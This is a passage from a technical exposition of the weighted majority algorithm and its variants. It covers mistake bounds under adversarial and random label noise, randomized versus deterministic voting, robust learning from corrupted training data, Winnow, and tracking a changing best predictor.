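For recorded mistakes, Theorem 8.1 sets a ceiling of 25 per cent on the share of false labels a learner can tolerate. At that rate, an adversary can make any deterministic learner disagree with at least half of the recorded labels. Filmus and colleagues point out that a factor of two can matter a great deal here, since an error rate of 25 per cent is useful and one of 50 per cent is no better than guessing. For true mistakes, the ceiling is 50 per cent.

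These percentages describe the worst case. A learner may do far better at the same corruption level if nobody is choosing the false labels to hurt it.

### Labels flipped at random

If random noise flips each label with probability p below one half, the true function has about pT anomalies after T trials, so the worst-case bound keeps growing with T.

The weights behave much better than this bound suggests. Compare the true function with a rival that disagrees with it on a fraction d of instances, and let the learner update on every trial. The ratio of their weights changes only when they disagree. The recorded label is then true with probability 1 − p, and the learner penalises the rival. With probability p it penalises the true function instead. The logarithm of the true function's weight divided by the rival's therefore rises on average by

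d(1 − p) ln(1/β) − dp ln(1/β) = d(1 − 2p) ln(1/β)

per trial. This is positive for every rival as long as p is below one half. It is the same property that Diochnos gives as the reason why learning by fitting the data works under random noise, namely that the noise preserves the expected ordering of the candidate functions. The flip rate may even differ from one instance to another. If it never exceeds p, the average gain is at least as large as the formula states.

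If p = 0.2, d = 0.1 and β = 1/2, the gain is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.693, or about 0.042 per trial. Over 1,000 trials the two functions disagree about 100 times. The recorded label matches the true function on about 80 of those trials and the rival on about 20, so the true function's final weight is about 2^60 times the rival's.

If the pool contains many rivals, the true function must outweigh all of them together. On each trial, each rival's weight relative to the true function's stays the same with probability 0.9, halves with probability 0.08 and doubles with probability 0.02, so each trial multiplies its expected value by 0.9 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.98. After 1,000 trials, that expected value is about 1.7 billionths. For 1,023 such rivals, the expected total is below two millionths, so the chance that they can outvote the true function is also below two in a million. By then the learner makes almost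 no true mistakes, but it disagrees with about 20 per cent of the recorded labels because those labels are false.

A milder penalty slows this process. At β = 0.5, the true function outweighs 1,023 equally bad alternatives combined once each has 10 more recorded errors than it does, which takes about 170 trials on average with these values of p and d. At β = 0.9, the gap must reach 66 errors, which takes about 1,100 trials.

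Updating only after mistakes helps against an adversary but hurts under random noise. Suppose the pool contains the true function and a rival that disagrees with it on every trial. While the learner follows the true function, it updates the weights only when a label is false, and each such update favours the rival. At p = 0.2, starting from equal weights, the learner follows the true function for five trials on average, until a false label puts the rival ahead. It then follows the rival for 1.25 trials on average, until a true label restores the tie. The learner therefore keeps making true mistakes on 20 per cent of trials, however long it runs. If it updated on every trial, that rate would fall towards zero. The choice of update rule therefore depends on whether random noise or an adversary is the greater concern.

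### Chance and an adversary together

Many data sets contain both random and deliberate errors. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) studies a setting in which an adversary alters a limited part of randomly generated data. Its motivating examples are systems that recommend content or advertisements, where a few malicious users distort the feedback but the operator cares about how well the system serves everyone else.

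Each predictor has a loss between 0 and 1 on every trial. For yes-or-no predictions, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The losses on different trials are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The best predictor's average loss is lower than any other's by at least Δ, the gap. The adversary sees the true losses and may change them before the learner observes them. The corruption level C is the sum, over all trials, of the largest change the adversary makes to any predictor's loss on that trial. Flipping a label changes every predictor's loss by 1, so for yes-or-no predictions C is the number of labels flipped. Random noise is part of the distribution, so it narrows the gap but does not count towards C. In the example above, the gap is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

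The learner assigns each predictor a probability in proportion to its weight, and its loss is the average of the predictors' true losses under those probabilities. Amir and colleagues use expected true losses to measure the learner's regret, its total loss minus that of the best single predictor. On trial t, a predictor with total recorded loss L has weight e^(−sL), where the step size s is √(ln n/t). This is β^L with β = e^(−s), so β rises over time. With 1,024 predictors, β is about 0.43 on trial 10, 0.77 on trial 100, 0.92 on trial 1,000 and 0.97 on trial 10,000. Littlestone and Warmuth kept β constant, but suggested at the end of their report that slowly raising it might help, particularly when the examples contain statistical noise.

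With this schedule, the expected regret is at most a constant times (ln n)/Δ + C, however many trials there are. The learner does not need to know Δ or C. The proof is easier to follow for a learner that knows Δ and keeps s fixed. A standard worst-case result limits its regret on the recorded losses to (ln n)/s plus s times a sum of squared differences between the predictors' losses and the best predictor's, weighted by the learner's probabilities. Each squared difference is at most 1, while choosing an inferior predictor costs at least Δ on average. The expected sum is therefore at most R/Δ, where R is the expected regret on the true losses. Passing from recorded to true losses adds at most 2C, so

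R ≤ (ln n)/s + 2C + (s/Δ)R.

Setting s to Δ/2 turns the last term into R/2, and solving for R gives R ≤ 4(ln n)/Δ + 4C. With 1,024 predictors, a gap of 0.06 and 100 flipped labels, this bound on R is about 860.

The proof for the changing step size has much larger constants. (ln n)/Δ is multiplied by 1,744 and C by 32, which gives a regret bound of about 205,000 for the same example. The result is therefore better evidence about how regret grows than about how large it is in a run of ordinary length.

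No learner can avoid regret proportional to C. Amir and colleagues show this with two predictors, one always right and one always wrong, in random order. The adversary reports a loss of zero for both during the first C trials, so the learner cannot tell them apart and its expected regret over those trials is at least C/2.

How the learner applies β to the weights matters as much as the schedule for raising it. The learner can recompute every weight on each trial by applying the current β to all of the predictor's errors so far, as the rule above does, or it can multiply the existing weight by the current β after each error, as in the original algorithm. With constant β, the two methods give the same weights. With rising β, multiplication permanently penalizes early errors more than later ones, and an adversary can exploit this by placing all its corrupted labels at the start.

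Suppose there are two predictors with a gap of 0.1, and for the first 100 trials the adversary reports a loss of 1 for the better one and 0 for the other. If the learner recomputes the weights from total losses, the better predictor catches up on average after about 1,000 further trials, since it gains 0.1 on each. If the learner multiplies the existing weights, the early penalties are so heavy that catching up takes about 10,500 trials. Amir and colleagues prove that the regret of the multiplying version can grow in proportion to C/Δ instead of C. In their simulations with two predictors, multiplying did better on clean data and much worse under corruption. A program that stores error counts instead of weights can recompute the weights without extra bookkeeping.

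*Multiplicative Reweighting for Robust Neural Network Optimization* (Bar, Koren and Giryes, 2021) cites the result as motivation for reweighting the training examples of neural networks.

Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, measures regret on the recorded losses instead. For the same kind of algorithm, with a step size of √(8 ln n/t), he proves a limit proportional to (ln n)/Δ + √(C(ln n)/Δ), and that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The constants are also smaller, and the limit for the example above is roughly 13,000. Quadrupling the corruption C doubles the second term. This regret can grow more slowly than C because the corruption also raises the best predictor's recorded loss.

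The two measures of regret differ by at most 2C, and Ito explains when each is appropriate. If the adversary corrupts the predictors' advice itself, the learner incurs the recorded losses, so regret should be measured with those. If it corrupts only what the learner observes, as with a false label, regret should be measured with the true losses, and the term proportional to C remains.

Later work removes the assumption that losses lie between 0 and 1. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven, 2025) assumes only a limit on the average squared loss. It shows that under this weaker assumption, a supposedly minor term in earlier guarantees, often the largest single loss, can exceed all the other terms. It also presents algorithms that avoid this problem.

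In *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, Shibukawa and Ito (2026) assume still less. They limit the average of the loss raised to some power r, greater than 1 and at most 2, and include a corruption budget C. For a learner given r and the limit, the extra loss from corruption grows as C^(1/r), which matches their lower bound. At r = 2 this is the square root that Ito had found, and it approaches C as extreme losses become more common. A learner given neither value can achieve nearly the same guarantee, with ln(nT) in place of ln n. It is still not known whether such a learner can avoid the dependence on T. For yes-or-no labels the losses are 0 or 1, so Ito's earlier bound already applies. The newer results matter for pools that forecast quantities with occasional extreme values, such as investment returns or electricity prices.

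## Choosing between a fixed vote and a randomized one

The adversary of Theorem 8.1 forces two mistakes per anomaly by waiting for each prediction and then choosing the opposite label. This fails if the learner predicts by tossing a coin and the adversary must choose the label before the toss. Littlestone and Warmuth show that each anomaly then adds little more than one expected mistake.

### Predicting in proportion to the weights

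The randomized version keeps the same weights and updates them on every trial, and differs only in how it predicts. It predicts 1 with probability q1/(q0 + q1), the share of the weight behind 1, instead of always predicting the side with more weight. If 70 per cent of the weight is behind rain, it predicts rain with probability 0.7.

The learner can get the same effect as a randomized vote by picking one predictor at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copying its prediction. Blum notes that the learner then needs to run only one predictor before it predicts, although it still needs all of them for the update. The method also works when the learner can't combine the advice by voting, such as when an operating system must choose one of several programs to manage its memory.

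For the proof, let F_t be the share of the total weight on the wrong side in trial t. This is also the probability that the learner makes a mistake, so the expected number of mistakes M is the sum of all the F_t. The update multiplies the wrong share by β, which leaves a fraction 1 − (1 − β)F_t of the total. As in the proof for the fixed vote, the final total is at least β^m. Therefore

β^m ≤ n · (1 − (1 − β)F_1) · (1 − (1 − β)F_2) · … · (1 − (1 − β)F_T).

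Taking natural logarithms and using ln(1 − x) ≤ −x gives

m ln β ≤ ln n − (1 − β)M,

and solving for M gives

M ≤ (ln n + m ln(1/β)) / (1 − β).

The bound on the randomized learner's expected mistakes is 1.39m + 2 ln n for β = 1/2 and 1.15m + 4 ln n for β = 3/4. Blum writes that randomizing "dilutes the worst case". A fixed vote does worst when slightly more than half of the weight is wrong, because the learner certainly errs and the total weight falls by only about a quarter (at β = 1/2). On the same trial, the randomized learner errs with probability of about one half.

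The table compares the two guarantees for a pool of 1,024 functions.

| β | Fixed vote: mistakes per anomaly | Randomized: expected mistakes per anomaly | Fixed vote, η = 20 | Randomized, η = 20 | Fixed vote, η = 1,000 | Randomized, η = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.85 | 2.56 | 88 | 59 | 3,863 | 2,566 |
| 0.5 | 2.41 | 1.39 | 72 | 42 | 2,433 | 1,400 |
| 0.9 | 2.05 | 1.05 | 176 | 90 | 2,189 | 1,123 |

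The method with the better guarantee can still do worse on a particular record. In the six-day example with Anna, Ben, Carla and David, the upper bound is 4.2 expected mistakes for the randomized vote and 7.2 mistakes for the fixed vote. The shares of weight on the wrong side were 0.25, 0.14, 0.69, 0.53, 0.32 and 0.38, so the randomized vote would make 2.3 mistakes on average, while the fixed vote made two.

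The bound limits the average number of mistakes over the coin tosses, so an unlucky learner can exceed it. If the tosses are independent of each other and of the labels, Littlestone and Warmuth show that the chance of exceeding a bound b on expected mistakes by a fraction a, for a up to 1, is at most e^(−a²b/3). For 20 anomalies and β = 1/2, the randomized vote therefore has at most about a 3 per cent chance of making more than 62 mistakes, while the fixed vote never makes more than 72.

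### How far the cost can fall

As β approaches 1, ln(1/β)/(1 − β) approaches 1 from above. Theorem 8.2 of Littlestone and Warmuth shows that no learner can do better. If F contains at least two functions, the best expected bound that any learner can guarantee, with or without a coin, is at least

opt(F, 0)/2 + η.

The adversary presents the same instances as in Theorem 8.1 but chooses all the labels in advance. It knows the algorithm, so it can calculate the probability that the learner will predict 1 on each trial, and it chooses whichever label the learner is less likely to predict. The learner therefore errs with probability at least 1/2 on each of the opt(F, 0) + 2η trials.

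Volodimir Vovk found a better way to turn the weights into a probability, with a bound exactly half that of the fixed vote for every β. At β = 1/2, his bound is 1.20(m + log2 n), compared with 1.39(m + log2 n) for predicting in proportion to the weights. The learner chooses its probability so that, for either label, its chance of a mistake is at most the resulting fall in the logarithm of the total weight, divided by 2 ln(2/(1 + β)). Summing these inequalities over all rounds gives the bound. Such a probability always exists. If a share r of the weight is on label 1, the two possible labels reduce the total weight to fractions 1 − r + βr and r + β(1 − r) of its previous value. These fractions add up to 1 + β, so their product is at most ((1 + β)/2)², and the two limits on the learner's chance of a mistake therefore add up to at least 1.

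With β = 1/2 and the weight split 70/30, the learner can satisfy both limits by following the heavier side with any probability between about 0.72 and 0.75. Once one side has 87.5 per cent of the weight, the learner may follow it with probability 1. The advantage over the simpler rule disappears as β approaches 1.

### Randomizing does not reduce the cost in true mistakes

Randomizing halves the mistakes per false label when mistakes are counted against the recorded labels. When they are counted against the true labels, no learner, randomized or not, can guarantee fewer than one mistake per false label. Suppose two functions disagree on an instance that appears 2η times, recorded with label 0 half of the time and label 1 the other half. Either function could be the true one, with η false labels. Every prediction on this instance is wrong under one function and right under the other, so the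 expected true mistakes under the two functions add up to 2η. The expected number is therefore at least η under at least one of them.

A fixed vote that updates only after mistakes comes close to this, with 1.05 true mistakes per false label for β = 0.9. The randomized version can make nearly twice as many because it updates on every trial. In the earlier example of Anna, Ben and ten false labels, it makes about 19 true mistakes on average at β = 1/2, compared with 11 for this fixed vote.

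Someone who wants to predict whether it will actually rain, and who fears that an adversary is corrupting the labels, has a better guarantee from the fixed vote that updates only after mistakes. Randomizing helps when predictions are scored against the recorded labels, as in a contest judged by the official record.

### Keeping the coin hidden

The proof uses the share of weight on the wrong side as the probability of a mistake, which is correct only if the label does not depend on the current toss. Littlestone and Warmuth call this requirement the weak independence condition. Given all instances, pool predictions and labels up to and including the current trial, the expected prediction must still equal the share of weight on 1. The adversary may know the algorithm, the weights and all earlier predictions, as long as it learns nothing about the toss before choosing the label.

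If the labels do not depend on the learner's predictions, the learner can draw one random number r between 0 and 1 at the start and use it for the whole run, predicting 1 whenever the weight share behind 1 is at least r. The bound on expected mistakes still holds, although the actual total may vary more than with independent draws. An adversary who reacts to earlier predictions can exploit a fixed r, because each prediction reveals whether r lies above or below a known share. After a few trials, the adversary can anticipate most predictions. Drawing a new number on every trial prevents this.

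The condition holds when an attacker alters the data file before training begins, or submits labels day by day but must commit to each one before the learner predicts. It fails when the attacker chooses labels in response to predictions. For example, a spammer with accounts on a mail service can see where the filter put a message and then report that decision as wrong. The condition also fails if the attacker can guess the starting value of the program's random number generator.

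An attacker that sees the toss can contradict every prediction and again force at least opt(F, 0) + 2η mistakes. A system that relies on the randomized guarantee therefore needs unpredictable random numbers and labels from people who have not seen its current prediction.

### The dispute over whether randomness helps

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, uses the hidden coin in an essay also called *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* to argue that the advantage of randomizing is an artefact of worst-case analysis. The essay starts from a puzzle. If a deck contains 70 per cent blue cards and 30 per cent red ones in random order, the best strategy is to bet blue every time, and betting blue only 70 per cent of the time loses more often. Yet the randomized learner, which does much the same by using its weights as probabilities, has a better bound than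 the fixed vote.

Randomizing the vote does not help the learner gather information. When the fixed and randomized versions both update on every trial, they receive the same labels and have the same weights throughout, whatever they predict. To find where the gain comes from, Yudkowsky imagines giving the adversary a copy of the random string. The learner makes the same predictions, but the improved bound no longer holds. He concludes that the randomized predictions are no more intelligent, and that the bound improves only because the proof assumes the adversary cannot see the random string.

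From this he derives the testable prediction that the fixed vote should make fewer mistakes on real problems, where outcomes are usually not chosen to defeat the learner, provided some predictors are right more than half of the time. He adds that comparing the algorithms' upper limits on mistakes does not prove which one does better in practice.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson accepts part of this in the comments on the essay. If the probability distribution of the inputs is fixed, some deterministic strategy always does at least as well as a randomized one, because a randomized strategy is an average of deterministic ones and at least one of them must match the average. But he objects that a programmer seldom knows the distribution. In his example, a quarter of the bits in an n-bit string are ones, all in the left half or all in the right, and the task is to find out which. For a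 million bits, any deterministic procedure may have to inspect 250,001 of them, while inspecting bits at random finds a one after four attempts on average, whatever the string.

Yudkowsky answered that "worst case" here means an environment that has access to everything except the bits designated as random. He argued that once the learner knows the environment's distribution, it should optimise for it. Aaronson objected that knowing the distribution is an enormous assumption.

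Others in the thread pointed out that harmful patterns can arise without any intelligence behind them. A simple version of the sorting algorithm quicksort is slowest on lists that are already in order, which are common. One programmer valued randomized components because he could reuse them without worrying about what input they would receive. But a commenter who simulated predictors with independent errors found that the randomized vote did worse on average, as Yudkowsky had predicted.

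Both sides accept the theorems but disagree about which environments a learner should prepare for. With the weighted vote, we can work out what the learner gives up under each choice.

### A 70/30 split in benign and hostile environments

The table shows how often each version disagrees with the record when 70 per cent of the weight is on rain in a given trial.

| What determines the label | Fixed vote | Randomized vote |
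|---|---|---|
| Chance, with the heavier side right 70% of the time | 30% | 42% |
| An adversary who knows the weights but not the toss | 100% | 70% |
| An adversary who also sees the toss | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the chance of rain is 70 per cent and the randomized learner predicts rain with probability 0.7. Its chance of error is 42 per cent, the sum of the chance that it predicts rain on a dry day (0.7 × 0.3) and the chance that it predicts a dry day when it rains (0.3 × 0.7). A fixed vote for rain is wrong 30 per cent of the time, so over a thousand such trials the randomized learner would make 120 more mistakes on average.

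But the weights change as the trials go on. Suppose the pool contains only Anna, who always gives the true label, and Ben, who always gives the opposite, while random noise flips 30 per cent of the labels. Both versions start with equal weights and update on every trial, and the fixed vote settles ties by a coin toss. Anna soon has nearly all the weight, and from then on the two versions almost always agree. Over an unlimited run at β = 1/2, the fixed vote makes on average 1.25 more recorded mistakes than Anna and the randomized vote makes 1.8 more, so randomizing adds about half a mistake in total. At β = 0.9, the weights separate more slowly and randomizing adds about six mistakes.

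Randomizing loses more accuracy when several predictors are about equally good and err independently. If three predictors with equal weights are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time, while a predictor picked at random is right only 70 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky's prediction is therefore sound for ordinary data.

In the hostile case, an adversary who knows the weights but not the toss can always record the label opposite to the heavier side's prediction. Starting from 70/30 with β = 1/2, the heavier side's share falls to 54 per cent, rises to 63 per cent, and then alternates between the two. The fixed vote is wrong on every trial, while the randomized learner is wrong on about 58 per cent of trials over a long run. Each of the two opposing groups of predictors is wrong on half. As the penalty becomes milder, the learner's error rate also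 approaches one half.

A randomized vote may make a few mistakes on benign data, but it can prevent an error rate of 100 per cent. When an attacker may have chosen the labels, the adversary in the proof is a realistic opponent, because contradicting a predictable vote doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

### The best possible randomized learner

Randomizing can at most halve the best mistake bound that a deterministic learner can guarantee. Any randomized learner has a deterministic counterpart that predicts 1 when the randomized learner would predict 1 with probability at least one half, and 0 otherwise. Whenever the deterministic learner errs, the randomized one had at least a 50 per cent chance of erring.

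Cesa-Bianchi, Freund, Helmbold and Warmuth asked in the 1990s whether a randomized learner could actually reach half the bound of their binomial-weights scheme, perhaps with a constant added. Later work settled particular ranges, such as a fixed number of anomalies with a sufficiently large pool. Filmus and colleagues settled the question for every pool of at least two predictors and every limit k on the best predictor's mistakes. If D is the binomial-weights bound, the best expected bound is

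D/2 plus at most a constant times √D.

For two predictors, the extra term provably grows in proportion to √D, so a constant is not enough. The answer to the original question is therefore strictly no, but the extra term becomes negligible relative to D as D grows. For 1,024 functions, half of the binomial-weights bound is about 33 with 20 anomalies and 1,070 with 1,000. The adversary in this analysis sees the learner's probability on each trial but not the result of the toss.

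The best mistake bound on clean data is known exactly for any class of functions. For a deterministic learner, it is the number of levels in Littlestone's tree of instances. For a randomized learner, the paths through the tree may differ in length, and the best expected bound is half the average length of a path that turns left or right at random, maximised over all valid trees. For example, among any three different functions, one instance separates one function from the other two, and a second instance separates those two. A random path has length 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the best expected bound is 0.75 mistakes, while the best deterministic bound is one.

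With up to k anomalies, the best bound on expected mistakes is k plus a term proportional to √(kd) + d, where d is opt(F, 0). *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) still cites this bound as settled and calculates d exactly for rules that answer "yes" within one or more intervals.

Picking a predictor at random in proportion to its weight is not optimal. Suppose one of 1,024 predictors is perfect, and on each trial exactly one of the remaining predictors is wrong and is eliminated, until only the perfect one is left. A learner that copies a randomly chosen remaining predictor makes 1/1,024 + 1/1,023 + … + 1/2 ≈ 6.5 mistakes on average. The optimal learner guarantees an average of at most half of log2 1,024, or five, because when most of the weight is on one side, it can follow the majority with a probability greater than the majority's share of the weight.

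The restriction can cause far more mistakes when the class is infinite. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (2026) studies learners that must predict with a single function from the class on each trial, but may choose it at random. On clean data, the best such learner makes at most a constant times d log T mistakes in expectation over T trials, and for some classes no such learner can improve on this rate. A learner free to combine functions can guarantee at most d mistakes, however large T is.

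### Learning a rule from a fixed training set

A randomized rule assigns each instance a probability and answers "yes" with that probability. Many systems learn from a finished data set and then apply the resulting rule to new cases. In that setting, the attacker chooses the corrupted examples before the rule makes its random choices, so the attacker cannot adapt the training labels to those choices.

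The benefit depends on what the attacker can corrupt. At noise rate p, a malicious adversary may replace only examples selected at random, each with probability p. A nasty adversary chooses which examples to replace, but the number it replaces must follow a binomial distribution with one trial per example and success probability p. In the label-only version of nasty noise, the adversary may change labels but not instances.

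*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) uses a single frequent instance to explain why deterministic rules cannot get below an error of about 2p under nasty noise. Suppose one sender accounts for 10 per cent of all mail, and two candidate rules differ only on whether that sender's mail is spam. An adversary who controls 5 per cent of all labels can flip the labels on half of this sender's messages, so the data look the same whichever rule is true. A deterministic rule must give all of this sender's messages the same label, so it may be wrong on 10 per cent of all mail, whereas a rule that tosses a coin for each message is wrong on 5 per cent on average.

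In online learning, the corresponding adversary could not cause more than one true mistake per false label, apart from small terms, even against a fixed vote. The online learner can change its answer to the same instance from one trial to the next, so it can divide its errors between the two candidate rules without randomizing. A deterministic rule applied after training cannot do this because it always gives the same answer to the same instance.

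Blanc determines the best error rates for randomized rules. The table omits a small excess error that shrinks as the number of examples grows.

| Type of corruption | Deterministic rule | Randomized rule | Both at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | p/(1 − p) | p/(2(1 − p)) | 5.3% and 2.6% |
| Nasty noise, any distribution of instances | 2p | 1.5p | 10% and 7.5% |
| Nasty noise, known distribution of instances | 2p | p | 10% and 5% |
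| Label-only nasty noise | 2p | p | 10% and 5% |

The result for malicious noise resolves a question that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues posed in 1999. They had proved that no learner could achieve an error below p/(2(1 − p)), but they could come close to that bound only with more examples than there were possible instances. With a reasonable number of examples, their method's error was only a seventh lower than the deterministic error. For nasty noise, researchers had known only that the best randomized error rate lay between p and 2p.

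To reach p under nasty noise that alters instances, the learner needs to know the distribution of instances before corruption, so that it can detect which kinds the adversary has added or removed. It can estimate this distribution from a large enough set of unlabelled examples, provided the adversary has not tampered with them. Unlabelled data are often cheap, so this is a practical way to reduce the harm from poisoned labelled examples.

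Blanc's learner for malicious noise also uses a weighted pool. It starts with one rule, then repeatedly searches for the rule against which its current answers have the largest loss, using a specially designed loss function, and adds weight to that rule. It stops when no rule gives a large loss. As in Vovk's method, the final probabilities are more extreme than the weights. If rules with 70 per cent of the weight predict "yes", the probability of answering "yes" must be at least 79 per cent and may be 100 per cent. Each search requires finding the rule that best fits a set of weighted examples, which can be computationally intractable.

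No single learner achieves the best rate for both malicious and label-only noise. A defender who does not know which to expect can use the learner for malicious noise, which guarantees an error of about 1.5p under either form of nasty noise.

An attacker can exploit a rule that tosses a new coin for every case by trying repeatedly. A spammer whose message has a 50 per cent chance of passing the filter can send it twice and raise the chance that a copy gets through to 75 per cent. The filter can avoid this by tossing the coin once for each distinct message and reusing the result, which makes the rule deterministic. Blanc proves that this conversion reduces accuracy only slightly if no single instance makes up a substantial share of the data. For a frequent instance, such as the sender with 10 per cent of the mail, Blanc suggests memorising the label. This is safe only if the defender can check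 the label against a trusted source.

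## Choosing the pool of predictors

With β = 1/2, doubling the pool adds 2.41 mistakes to the bound but doubles the computing time of every trial. A pool of a million predictors raises the bound by only 24 mistakes over a pool of a thousand, yet takes a thousand times as long. As Littlestone and Warmuth point out, running time therefore limits the pool's size before the mistake bound does.

### Fixed functions or learning programs

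Suppose each e-mail has 1,000 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it contains a particular word, and a message is spam exactly when it has at least one of five of these attributes. Such a rule is called a disjunction. A learner that does not know which five attributes matter can fill the pool with all disjunctions of five attributes, about 8.25 trillion in total. With β = 1/2, the algorithm then makes at most 103 mistakes plus 2.41 for each anomaly. This guarantee is good, but no practical filter can update trillions of weights after a message.

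Littlestone's 1988 algorithm, Winnow, needs only one weight per attribute. It predicts "spam" if the weights of the attributes present in the message total more than a threshold. After a mistake it changes only those weights, multiplying them by a fixed factor if the label was "spam" and dividing them by it otherwise. *Tracking the best disjunction*, by Auer and Warmuth, analyses a version that makes at most 136 mistakes in this example, plus 3.4 for each attribute error. Attribute errors are the attributes of a message that would have to change for the correct rule to agree with the recorded label. If a message with all five spam attributes is labelled "not spam", the false label counts as five attribute errors and adds 17 mistakes to the bound. Replacing trillions of weights with a thousand raises the bound only a little on clean data, but a false label can then add seven times as many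 mistakes to it.

Winnow can also learn rules that answer "yes" when at least r of k relevant attributes are present. Its best settings then depend on r. With N attributes, Winnow tuned for values up to r0 makes at most a constant times k · r0 · log N mistakes, but it may make far more if r is larger than r0. Littlestone and Warmuth avoid guessing r by running several copies and taking a weighted vote. For 1,000 attributes, they would tune 11 copies to the values 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. One of these values is at least r and less than 2r, so the copy tuned to it has a mistake bound at most twice the best available. With β = 1/2, the vote makes at most 2.41 times as many mistakes as that copy, plus eight.

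This vote protects the learner from a bad setting but not from false labels. All 11 copies differ only in their settings and learn from the same labels, so one false label can damage the weights inside every copy and cause several later mistakes. Training the copies on separate parts of the data would limit the damage.

Goldman and Warmuth (1993), in *Learning Binary Relations Using Weighted Majority Voting*, compare a huge pool with a practical one on the same problem. An allergist must predict a yes-or-no result for every pairing of a patient with an allergen. The patients fall into a few types, each with identical results, but the allergist does not know who belongs to which type. With 1,000 patients, 100 allergens and 16 types, there are 100,000 results to predict. A pool with one predictor for each way of sorting the patients into types guarantees at most 5,600 mistakes, but the number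 of predictors has more than 1,200 digits. The practical method keeps one weight for each of the 499,500 pairs of patients. It predicts a patient's result by a weighted vote of the other patients' known results for the same allergen. It guarantees at most about 36,200 mistakes, more than six times the bound for the huge pool.

### Several good predictors

The bound improves if the pool contains more than one good predictor. Suppose k of the n predictors make at most m mistakes each. Together they keep a weight of at least kβ^m, so the proof of Corollary 2.1 now gives Corollary 2.2:

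M ≤ (log(n/k) + m log(1/β)) / log(2/(1 + β)).

With 1,024 predictors, β = 1/2 and a single good predictor that makes ten mistakes, the weighted majority algorithm makes at most 48 mistakes. If 64 of the predictors make at most ten mistakes each, the bound falls to 33, because log2(n/k) = 4 replaces log2 n = 10 in the formula, where n is the number of predictors and k is the number of good ones.

Corollary 2.3 replaces m with the average number of mistakes in the group. If k predictors make m̂ mistakes in total, their final weights add up to at least kβ^(m̂/k), because the sum for a given m̂ is smallest when all k predictors make the same number of mistakes. Suppose 32 of the 64 good predictors make five mistakes each and the other 32 make 15 each. The average is still ten, so the bound is still 33. Corollary 2.1, applied to one of the predictors with five mistakes, gives a bound of 36.

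The bound therefore depends on the proportion of good predictors rather than the size of the pool. Adding a second copy of every predictor changes nothing except the running time. Adding variants of a promising method can lower the bound if enough of them predict well. But having more good predictors reduces only the logarithmic term. Even if all 64 good predictors match the true labels, each false label counts as a mistake for every one of them and adds 2.41 mistakes to the bound.

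### When the best predictor changes

A predictor that does well for a year may do badly afterwards, for instance because spammers have changed their wording. The ordinary algorithm can be slow to adjust. Suppose that in a pool of two, Anna is right and Ben is wrong for 1,000 trials, and then they switch. If the learner halves a predictor's weight every time it is wrong, Ben's weight is 1/2^1000 when they switch, and the learner follows Anna through 1,000 mistakes before the two weights are equal.

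Littlestone and Warmuth's variant WML stops reducing a weight once it is small. The learner chooses a number γ below 1/2 and multiplies a weight by β only if that weight is more than γ/n of the pool's total weight, so no predictor's share can fall below βγ/n. With γ = 0.01, Ben's weight stops falling at 1/256 of Anna's, and after the change the learner makes at most nine mistakes before it follows him.

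The floor slightly weakens each update. The predictors that are too small to penalise hold at most a share γ of the total between them, so each mistake leaves at most

u = (1 + β)/2 + (1 − β)γ

of the total weight. In return, the proof can start afresh at any trial, because every predictor still has a share of at least βγ/n at that point. Divide the sequence into segments in any way. If segment i has l_i trials and its best predictor makes m_i mistakes, the learner makes at most

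min(l_i, (log(n/(βγ)) + m_i log(1/β)) / log(1/u))

mistakes in that segment, and the bound for the whole sequence is the sum over all segments. The learner does not need to know where the segments begin. With 1,024 predictors, β = 1/2 and γ = 0.01, each segment costs at most 43 mistakes if some predictor is right throughout it. Each mistake by the segment's best predictor adds 2.47 to the bound, compared with 2.41 for the ordinary algorithm.

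The same bound covers a burst of bad labels, because the burst can be treated as a separate segment. Suppose one of the 1,024 functions gives every true label, and an attacker falsifies 200 labels in a row. The ordinary bound is 505 mistakes. With the floor, the learner makes at most 43 before the burst, 200 during it and 43 afterwards, for a total of 286. For bursts of up to 44 labels, the ordinary bound is at least as low. The floor gives no such advantage against the adversary of Theorem 8.1, who mixes false labels with true ones.

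The more useful guarantee is that once the labels are true again, the learner makes at most 43 further mistakes, however long the burst lasted. Without a floor on the weights, a learner that updates on every trial may need about one trial to recover for each false label in the burst.

Auer and Warmuth add the same kind of floor to Winnow's weights so that it can follow a disjunction whose attributes change over time. An attribute that was misleading early on may become relevant later, and its weight must then recover quickly.

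### Infinite pools

A pool can even be infinite, provided the initial weights have a finite sum. Littlestone and Warmuth give the i-th predictor a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), and these weights add up to 1. No program can store infinitely many weights, so the learner starts with the first few predictors and brings in more after its own mistakes, soon enough that the missing ones never hold much weight. For every i, the number of mistakes is at most

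(log2(i(i + 1)) + m_i log2(1/β) + 1) / log2(2/(1 + β)),

where m_i is the number of mistakes the i-th predictor makes. The final 1 in the numerator pays for leaving out the rest of the list.

With slowly falling initial weights and β = 1/2, the number of active predictors grows quickly, reaching about 97,000 after 20 mistakes. With initial weights of 1/2^i, the learner runs only 17 predictors after 20 mistakes, but those far down the list start with almost no weight. If the hundredth predictor is perfect, the bound is 34 mistakes with the slowly falling weights and 243 with the halving ones. An infinite pool therefore involves the same tradeoff between mistakes and computing time as a finite one.

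### How good the binomial weights are

When the pool of functions is finite and the learner knows a limit η on the anomalies, the binomial weights described earlier, which count the remaining copies of each function, do better than powers of β. *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1994) calls this algorithm Binomial Weighting and proves that its bound never exceeds the weighted majority bound, whatever β the learner picks. As the number of predictors or anomalies grows, the ratio of the Binomial Weighting bound to the best achievable bound approaches 1.

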